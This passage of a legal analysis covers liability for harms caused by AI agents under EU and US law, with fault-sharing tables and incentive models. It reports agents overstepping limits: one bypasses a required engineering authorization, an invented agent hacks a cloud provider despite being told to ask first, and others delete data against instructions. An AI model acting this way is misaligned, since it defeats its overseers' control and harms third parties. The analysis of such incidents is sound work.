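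Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). The exemption could protect volunteers who write an open-source agent, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects.

Many agent developers are American. Article 8(1)(c) lets an injured person also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. Someone who subscribes directly on a US website may find that neither exists, and would then have to claim against the American company itself.

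### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but under recital 30 the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular customer expected. The claimant doesn't have to design a safer alternative. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed in Article 7(2), of which five matter most for agents.

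The first consideration is the agent's presentation and instructions. If a developer advertises that its agent "always asks before deleting", people are entitled to expect it to ask before every deletion. They are entitled to expect less from an agent sold to professional programmers with a description of its risks than from one sold to families for tidying their files.

Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration (Recital 31). People who approve a long series of requests without reading them behave in much the same way, so a developer can't assume every click on "approve" reflects a careful decision.

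The third factor is a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to recital 32, people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behavior, and a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behavior causes harm. This goes further than California's AB 316, which still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

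A court must also consider how other products can foreseeably affect the agent. Agents are built to operate other software, some of which deletes things permanently without confirmation. A developer that connects its agent to a photo library should expect a delete function with no undo and design the agent to account for it.

The last of the five is compliance with safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Recital 32 states that a vulnerability can make a product defective, which may cover an agent that is easy to hijack through prompt injection. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital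 products* (2026). Such a report would be useful evidence for a claimant who could obtain it.

The list also includes a factor for products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, the example in Recital 33. If a company sold a separate guard to block an agent's dangerous commands, a court would likewise consider whether the guard had failed to block them.

Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. A claimant therefore can't prove a defect just by showing that a rival's agent breaks fewer rules, or that the developer later added a gate, but can still use either fact as evidence of the safety that people are entitled to expect.

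### Warnings and written restrictions

Recital 31 states that warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every possible side effect. The American rule that the Texas court applied in the tire case is narrower, because under it a manufacturer can't substitute a warning for a safer design only if that design was reasonably possible.

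The word "otherwise" leaves room for argument, though. Instructions are part of a product's presentation, so a court has to consider them when it decides whether the product is defective. A developer could say that its warnings told the public what to expect, and that a product which meets those expectations isn't defective. That argument is reasonable for an experimental tool aimed at experts but weak for a consumer product, because the test depends on what people are *entitled* to expect. If it depended on what they actually expect, any seller could lower the standard by announcing that its product is unreliable.

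A statement such as Cursor's that rules are "suggestions, not guarantees" would therefore do little to protect the developer from liability if a court found that an agent with access to someone's files should have had a safeguard against unwanted deletions.

A prompt-level restriction written by the developer is part of the agent's design, as it probably would be under American law. A court would have to decide whether an agent that relied on this restriction was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and evidence that the model often failed to follow it would count against the developer.

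If the user wrote the restriction, the developer can argue that it never promised the agent would obey every such rule. Most courts would probably give that argument little weight if the rule was "don't delete anything", because obeying a plain instruction about deletion is close to the least people can expect from an agent that handles their files.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them (Article 10(1)), but Article 9 lets someone who presents a plausible claim obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. For an agent, that would include the system prompt, the record of its tool calls, its approval settings and any tests of how often it breaks rules. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would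 help when the evidence is thousands of lines of logs.

Many European courts have traditionally given litigants much less power than American courts do to demand documents from each other. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has accepted that the Directive goes beyond the country's existing disclosure rules.

Article 10 then tells courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

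| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causation |
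| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes files after being told to delete nothing is a fairly good match, but one that deletes too much after a vague request to "clean up" is not, because the user did ask it to delete something.

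The last presumption in the table is the most useful one against an AI system. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and says that claimants don't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. But a claimant who blames a missing gate may not need this presumption, since they can use the logs to show that the agent sent the command and that nothing held it.

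### Defenses and shared responsibility

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defense where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update its agent remotely will rarely be able to use this defense.

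The development risk defense in Article 11(1)(e) applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. Researchers have repeatedly documented agents breaking written rules, so the defense is very unlikely to succeed for that general problem. It might still work for a new kind of attack. Member states can abolish or limit the defense, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

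A model developer has a better defense under Article 11(1)(f), which exempts a component maker from liability if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. Anthropic could use this defense if its model behaved about as well as people could expect and the defect was a harness that ran every command.

If several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the injured person recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under Article 14. Terms of service can't limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person (Article 15), so a clause capping damages at a year's subscription fees has no effect on these claims.

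Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party contributes to harm that a defect also caused. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The rule largely settles the prompt injection problem in the claimant's favor. The claimant still has to show that the agent was defective, and a successful attack may not prove that if the agent had good defenses.

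The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the damages (Article 13(2)). Recital 55 gives the example of failing to install an update. Switching off a safeguard against deletions after receiving a clear explanation of the risk could also count as fault.

### An agent deletes family photographs

Suppose a mother subscribes to an AI agent first released in January 2027. She asks it to sort 20,000 family photographs into folders by year and adds "don't delete anything." The agent classifies 6,000 as near-duplicates and permanently deletes them. A recovery firm charges her €900 and restores 4,500 of them.

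She is an individual, and the photographs are data she doesn't use for work, so the loss falls within Article 6(1)(c). The developer sold the agent to sort files. Computers have offered a recycle bin for decades, which supports her argument that people are entitled to expect a chance to undo a deletion. She can also argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction and ask the court to presume that the agent was defective.

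She can recover the €900, because recital 20 includes the cost of restoring data. The Directive has no minimum claim, whereas the old rules made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. If the court decided that she was 20% responsible because she had no backup, she would get €720. But she could get nothing for the 1,500 lost photographs, which matter most to her, because they have no market price and Article 6(2) lets her recover for distress only if her country's law allows it.

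If she had kept a free backup, she would probably have no material loss at all.

### The same agent deletes a business database

Now suppose a catering company uses the same agent, with the same missing gate, and loses its database of bookings. Rebuilding the records costs €15,000 and the company loses €45,000 in orders. None of this is recoverable under the Directive:

| | Family photographs | Business database |
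|---|---|---|
| Who suffered the loss | An individual, covered by Article 5(1) | A company, not covered |
| What the agent destroyed | Private data, covered by Article 6(1)(c) | Data used for work, not covered |
| Financial loss | Recoverable if it results from the lost data | Not recoverable |
| Remaining options | Contract and national tort law as well | Contract and national tort law only |

A caterer trading in her own name would pass the first test, because she is an individual, but she would fail the second. Her customers couldn't use the Directive to recover the cost of a ruined party either, because under recital 24 purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself.

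The Directive oddly gives less protection to data used for both work and home than to physical property used for both. It excludes physical property only if people use it *exclusively* for work, but recital 22 excludes data used for work "even if not exclusively so". The EU's stated reason for the data exclusion is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If an agent wrecked a freelance photographer's laptop and the pictures on it, she could claim for the laptop if she also used it at home, but not for family portraits that she also used to advertise her business.

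Some claims are still possible when an agent is used in a business. If an agent deleted a clinic's allergy records and the wrong drug then injured a patient, the patient could claim for personal injury. It is less clear whether customers could claim if a photo-storage company's agent deleted their albums. The customers use the pictures privately, but the company uses them to run its business, and the text doesn't specify whose use counts.

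The Directive also does not cover stolen money, even when the victim is a consumer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear any resulting losses. Such a customer would have to rely on banking law, contract or national tort law.

### The AI Act as evidence

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers, roughly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers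 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

If a provider breaches a duty meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the breach could trigger the presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive. A deployer usually isn't a manufacturer, so its breach would be more useful as evidence of carelessness in a claim under national law.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for the remaining high-risk systems to August 2028. Until the duties apply, a claimant can cite them as a description of good practice but can't argue that a company breached them.

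The two laws also overlap less than they appear to. Agents that sort photographs or write code usually aren't high-risk under the AI Act. Agents that screen job applicants are, but the typical harm is discrimination, which doesn't create liability under the Directive (recital 24). The AI Act is likely to matter more for agents that work in medical devices or control water and power supplies, where a failure can injure people.

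### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault under national law. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, so it might have helped the caterer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

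*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages." The Product Liability Directive already does much the same for software when an individual is physically injured or loses private files. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act won't compensate the caterer for its database, so without the withdrawn directive the company has to rely on its contract and on national fault rules that differ across 27 countries.

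## How a loss is divided among developer, deployer and user

Under the EU's new rules, an injured person can collect the full amount from any liable company. American states differ on this, and in most of them a jury first assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. Jurors have no formula for setting the percentages, but the American Law Institute advises considering how each party behaved, including whether it knew about the risk, and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm.

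An agent's deployer will often bear a share of the loss, because the deployer decides what the agent can access. The size of that share depends on which precautions a reasonable business would have taken and on who else could have prevented the loss.

### What a careful deployer does

A careful deployer gives the agent only the permissions its task needs and keeps test work away from live data. It also stores backups where the agent can't delete them, and has a person review actions that are hard to undo. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covered limited access, separate test environments and backups long before businesses deployed AI agents. The catalogue is mandatory only for federal agencies, but other organizations would have trouble convincing a jury that such basic precautions were unreasonable.

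PocketOS had a separate test environment but left a token for the live system where an agent working there could read it.

Backups reduce the damage from a deletion but don't prevent it, as a seat belt does in a crash. Some states let a jury reduce the damages awarded to a driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt, while others forbid this by statute. Those statutes don't cover lost data, so a defendant can ask the jury to subtract whatever a sensible backup would have saved.

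Human review only works if the agent can't bypass it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives a real example. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorize the change, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix without his authorization.

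A deployer may answer that its competitors run agents the same way. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A gale had sunk coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that had led other captains to take shelter. Only one tug company supplied its boats with receivers. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because receivers were cheap and reliable and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

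By the same reasoning, a deployer that relied on a prompt to restrict its agent can't defend itself just by proving that everyone else did too. Common practice is still evidence, and Hand accepted that it usually matches reasonable care. The deployer's position is weakest where its cloud host offered an access token with narrower permissions for free.

The user can also be careless, for example by approving a deletion request without reading it. If the user is an employee, the employer is vicariously liable for the mistake, so the deployer normally pays the user's share.

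### Security guidance on relying on prompts

A claimant can use published guidance to show what a reasonable company would have done. Most guidance isn't binding and a jury can disagree with it, but a defendant that ignored it will need to explain why.

The most useful guidance for a claimant comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that a system prompt should not be "used as a security control", and that critical checks on what a user or program may do "must not be delegated to the LLM". If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and an attacker who learns about the limit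 may find a way past it.

OWASP was writing mainly about attackers, so a defendant could argue the advice doesn't apply to an agent that breaks a rule without outside interference. But OWASP also warns that training a behavior into a model doesn't guarantee the model will always follow it. A defendant has a better argument when no software could have enforced the rule, because OWASP tells developers to avoid controlling behavior through prompts "where possible".

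Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training company. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and that a company should remove any data the user isn't cleared to see before it reaches the model. TechInformed reports that government agencies recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records.

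A claimant can't yet cite a NIST standard that specifically rejects system prompts. NIST is planning "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI, including two for agents. In October 2026, its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposals and did not mention system prompts.

But the claimant can cite the industry's own comments to NIST. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes these comments, which came from companies and other organizations. Almost all of them, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing security standards to agents rather than write a separate set. A company that takes this position can't easily argue that an existing rule, such as limiting access, doesn't apply to its agent.

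### Model developers and the component rule

A company that supplies only the model has a good argument for bearing a small share of the loss or none. Under § 5 of the Restatement on product liability, as in *Garcia*, a component maker is liable only for defects in the component itself and for defects caused by integrating it into a product, if the maker substantially participated in that integration. Without this limit, a company that made valves would have to study every machine that contained one.

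According to the official commentary, giving technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. A model developer could therefore publish a guide to writing prompts without becoming responsible for every agent built on its model. The developer would take on more risk by helping a customer decide which commands the customer's agent may run without approval.

Unlike a valve, a model picks the command that does the damage, so claimants will want to show that the model itself was defective. But it is difficult to identify a better way to train it. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which usually means a flaw that makes a product depart from its own design. Claimants can prove a manufacturing defect without proposing an alternative design, and the maker is liable however careful it was.

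That would be of limited help to claimants, because they would still have to prove that the data was inadequate. Some members of IMDA's working group thought this would be nearly impossible, since nobody can say definitively how many examples a model needs for a given task.

Axios raises the case of a business whose agent uses a model with public weights, runs on a cloud provider's computers, and harms another company. Under § 5, the business that built the agent is the most likely to pay, and the model's developer may not even know the agent exists.

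### Controls the deployer turned down

An agent developer may owe no share of the loss if it offered a control that an informed deployer declined. This rule comes from *Scarangella*, the school bus case, and it can defeat claims by people who had no part in the decision. In that case, the bus company had declined the alarm, and the injured person was one of its drivers.

New York's highest court returned to this problem in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019). Elias Fasolas had rented a small loader, and a tree entered its open cab and killed him. Bobcat sold an optional kit with a protective door, but the loader he rented didn't have the kit. His estate argued that the *Scarangella* defense made no sense for rented machines, because the customer in danger doesn't choose the equipment. The court refused to exclude rentals from the defense and ordered a new trial.

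Customers of an agent's deployer are in much the same position. If PocketOS had knowingly declined an approval gate, Cursor could use that decision against the car-rental businesses, even though they knew nothing about it. The businesses would still have a claim against PocketOS, but PocketOS might not be able to pay.

### The Tesla verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a crash after Tesla had stated a limit but didn't enforce it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

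Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". But Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere from motorways to two-lane county roads like this one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The software limited cruise control to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator.

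Autopilot also had a control for inattentive drivers. If a driver ignored enough warnings, the car switched Autopilot off, which Tesla called a strikeout. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. An agent developer has similar knowledge if it checks its logs and sees a customer approving every request within a second.

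After an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla didn't reply. The claimants could use that recommendation much as a claimant against an agent developer could use OWASP's advice.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was the only real cause. He had admitted that watching the road was his job, and even the claimants' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. Judge Beth Bloom still sent the case to a jury, because a crash can have several legal causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

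In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Compensatory damages totaled about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Florida law doesn't require Tesla to cover McGee's share, and McGee had already settled with the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

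Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Four business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that restricting Autopilot by location was not industry custom in 2019. *The T.J. Hooper* partly answers this argument, and General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. The groups' argument about automatic braking is stronger. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, which could cause a rear-end collision.

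Three states have also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive award would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury mostly blamed the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026.

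If the verdict stands, an agent developer's share could still be higher than Tesla's third. Tesla's written limit was addressed to a human driver, who ignored it and was also extremely careless. When an agent doesn't follow its prompt, the developer's own product has failed, and the user may have only assigned a routine task. However, jurors may be less willing to blame a company for a lost database than for a death.

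### Dividing a $300,000 loss

Suppose an agent destroys an outside business's data, and the business loses $300,000, which it can recover in tort. The jury assigns 10% of the responsibility to the model developer, 40% to the agent developer, 20% to the tool provider and 30% to the deployer. The table shows what each pays, first if all four can pay and then if the agent developer is insolvent and pays nothing.

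| | Share | All can pay | Agent developer insolvent, several liability | Agent developer insolvent, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 10% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent developer | 40% | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Tool provider | 20% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer | 30% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| **Victim receives** | | **$300,000** | **$180,000** | **$300,000** |

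Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim loses the insolvent company's $120,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $300,000 from any one defendant, which then has to seek contributions from the others. The last column assumes that the three solvent companies split the missing $120,000 in proportion to their own shares, so they pay an extra $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000.

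Joint and several liability gives victims a reason to sue a large AI company even when it was only slightly at fault. The model developer in this example might have to pay $300,000 and then spend years trying to recover $250,000 of it.

How much the victim can collect depends on the state. Florida generally uses several liability. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so a victim there could collect the full $300,000. In Texas, a defendant usually has to be more than 50% responsible before it owes more than its own share. No defendant in this example is more than 50% responsible, so the victim would get $180,000.

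Prompt injection creates a similar gap, because the attacker is at fault but nobody can find them. If a jury in a several-liability state assigned half the responsibility to the attacker, the victim would lose half the damages. Under the American Law Institute's solution, a company that negligently failed to guard against an attack is also liable for the attacker's share, but not every state follows it.

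### When the deployer is the one suing

Suppose instead that the deployer loses the $300,000 itself and sues the other companies for negligence. How far its own fault reduces the damages depends on the state:

| State rule | Deployer 30% at fault | Deployer 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault (such as California and New York) | $210,000 | $135,000 |
| Nothing if more than half at fault (such as Texas and Florida) | $210,000 | $0 |
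| Nothing if at fault at all (such as Virginia and Maryland) | $0 | $0 |

A company such as PocketOS could plausibly be found either more or less than 50% responsible for its loss. PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach and could find no recent backup of its own, but Cursor's agent requested the deletion and Railway's API deleted everything without a delay. In Texas, a few percentage points could decide whether such a company recovered half its loss or nothing.

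### Why the economic loss rule often sends the dispute to contract

The economic loss rule may prevent a deployer from suing the developer in tort, in which case a court wouldn't divide the loss between them by percentage of fault. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the companies using the ships couldn't sue the turbines' manufacturer in tort. The main reason for the rule, as the court explained, is that commercial parties can bargain over who bears the risk that a product won't work, and a buyer who accepts more of the risk can ask for a lower price.

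The rule usually has an exception for damage to other property, and a deployer will argue that its database is separate from the agent. Insurance disputes raise a similar question, because policies often cover only physical or tangible damage, and courts have disagreed about whether harm to data qualifies. An Arizona federal court held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that computers had suffered physical damage when they lost their programming. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property.

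Even if the database is other property, some courts apply the economic loss rule when both sides could have expected that kind of damage at the time of the sale. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), dairy farmers said that a badly designed milking system had injured their cows. The Michigan Supreme Court limited them to remedies under sales law because injury to cows was an obvious risk of a bad milking system. Damage to a database is just as obvious a risk when someone buys an agent to work on databases.

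Outsiders whose own property is unharmed may be unable to recover their financial losses in negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak forced thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover in negligence, partly because such a disaster spreads financial losses so widely that a court has no clear place to cut off liability. The car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS would face that argument if they sued Cursor or Railway.

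California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate a restaurant's premises, and the restaurant could sue for lost business although it had no contract with the contractor. The work was clearly meant to affect that one tenant. Cursor and Railway, by contrast, probably did not know which businesses used PocketOS.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

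Once tort claims are set aside, the dispute depends mostly on the contract, which the vendor usually wrote. In IMDA's paper, a fictional company's terms include the disclaimer "Users remain responsible for actions by the agent". A disclaimer is meant to prevent liability from arising at all.

Under a cap, the vendor accepts some liability but limits the amount. If the cap is the past year's fees, a deployer that paid $12,000 and lost $300,000 of its own could recover at most 4% of its loss, even if the vendor was entirely to blame.

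An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so it can change who pays after a jury has divided fault. In the example of the outside business that lost $300,000, the deployer might have agreed to indemnify the agent developer for claims arising from the agent's use. If all four companies can pay, the agent developer would then pass its $120,000 share on to the deployer, which would pay $210,000 in total even though the jury found it only 30% responsible. If the agent developer had instead indemnified the deployer, the deployer would pay nothing. Neither indemnity changes what the outside business can collect.

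Courts don't enforce every contractual limit on liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning skyscraper in Manhattan. New York's highest court held that the contract's limits wouldn't protect the company if it had been grossly negligent, meaning recklessly indifferent to others' rights. The California Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't cap damages for willful injury. An ordinary bug wouldn't meet either standard, but a vendor's conduct might if it knew its confirmation gate had stopped working and kept telling customers to rely on it.

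IMDA's working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility and leave the whole risk with the end user, who has the least power to negotiate. Singapore and some other countries have laws against unfair contract terms. American businesses have less protection, because courts generally expect them to read what they sign.

### Singapore's example of an agent that didn't ask

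IMDA's group of more than 20 people included academics, lawyers in private practice, and staff from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group tested these ideas on an invented case. Alice uses an agent that company Y sells to the public. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, but Z is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z, which causes more downtime and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people become victims of identity theft.

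The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice first, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group listed what each party could reasonably have done:

| Party | Possible reasonable measures |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add safeguards against illegal acts, and disclose known gaps such as how often it asks for confirmation |
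| Tool provider | Perhaps block known harmful websites, though its tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent follows instructions, add safeguards if it doesn't, and provide ways for users to oversee it |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it to some extent |
| Cloud provider Z | Use normal security, and perhaps take measures against agents |

The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It considered her instruction a sensible precaution, and members doubted that someone who buys an agent to save time should have to watch it constantly. OWASP's advice is consistent with this because it is addressed to the people who build these systems. Alice may not be expected to do more than write a rule, but Y could have made the agent wait for her approval.

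The group did not assign percentages. It thought everyone might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and the identity theft victims might recover nothing in negligence. Some members favored strict liability, with one company paying the victims first and then seeking contributions from the others. Other members objected that this would treat a company that invested in testing and safeguards the same as one that didn't.

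Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The case for holding the lab primarily responsible is good where the model disobeyed a clear instruction, since only the lab can change how the model was trained. The lab is also more likely than a small software company to have the money to cover the loss.

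But Lior's view is hard to reconcile with the component rule, which protects a lab that sold a sound model to someone else. It also fits some accidents better than others. In Alice's case, the lab could have trained the model to respect her instruction and refuse to hack anyone. At PocketOS, Railway could have prevented the loss with the delay it already used on its dashboard, and Anthropic had no control over that delay.

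## Whether liability would move firms from prompts to enforced controls

The prospect of paying for an accident can lead companies to replace an instruction in a prompt with a control the agent can't ignore. Almost any liability rule would give a developer a reason to install a cheap control, such as a delay before a deletion takes effect. Whether a developer installs an expensive one depends heavily on the liability rule and on contracts that cap damages.

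### The party that could prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the loss for the least money.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argues that developers of AI agents are often the cheapest cost avoiders. They control the system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users usually lack the expertise and access to do much to prevent harm.

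That is right for most consumers, but less clear for PocketOS. Railway could have prevented the deletion by extending a delay it had already built, and PocketOS could have prevented it by denying the agent access to one token. Which firm is better placed to prevent harm also depends on the restriction. An agent developer can hold every recognizable deletion for approval, but only the deployer knows that a discount above 15% needs a manager's consent.

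Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed a slightly different test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They would put the loss on the party best placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of accidents, and to act on the comparison. This test favors holding the agent's developer liable, since the developer can learn from its customers' sessions how often the agent attempts something destructive.

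### One gate under two liability rules

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a company will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it will meet the legal standard as long as that is cheaper than paying damages. If courts set the standard correctly and victims always recover, a company takes the same care under both rules.

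Take the invented business from earlier, where a $60,000 gate cuts the expected annual loss from $200,000 to $20,000. Suppose that the developer bears the cost of the gate and that somebody else suffers the loss. Under strict liability, a developer that has to pay a share *s* of the loss installs the gate if:

$60,000 + *s* × $20,000 < *s* × $200,000, which means *s* > 1/3

Under negligence, suppose that installing the gate is enough to satisfy the duty of care. The developer then pays $60,000 and no damages. Without the gate, it has a chance *q* of losing in court and paying the full loss, so it installs the gate if:

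$60,000 < *q* × $200,000, which means *q* > 30%

This slightly overstates the pressure on the developer, because a claimant must show that the gate would have prevented the loss. If courts award only the $180,000 that the gate would have saved, the threshold rises to one third.

Now suppose the contract caps the developer's liability at $12,000 per incident. The business has one incident a year without the gate and one every ten years with it, so the gate saves the developer only $10,800 a year in damages. The developer won't spend $60,000 on the gate, even if it is certain to lose every case.

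These results change completely with the cheaper, narrower gate described earlier. It interrupted only tasks that involved deleting something, and those interruptions cost $3,000 a year in staff time. The table is based on the generous assumptions that this gate prevents as many losses as the broader one and costs nothing to build.

| | $60,000 gate | $3,000 gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss needed under strict liability | More than 33% | More than 1.7% |
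| Chance of losing in court needed under negligence | More than 30% | More than 1.5% |
| With certain liability capped at $12,000 per incident | Not worth installing | Worth installing |

A deployer that suffers the loss also has a reason to want the gate. If it knew these figures, it would pay the developer $60,000 to avoid $180,000 in losses, and the cap wouldn't matter. But deployers rarely know how often their agents break rules. Outsiders such as the car-rental businesses can't bargain with the developer. The economic loss rule may also leave them without a claim, which would weaken the developer's incentive much as a cap does.

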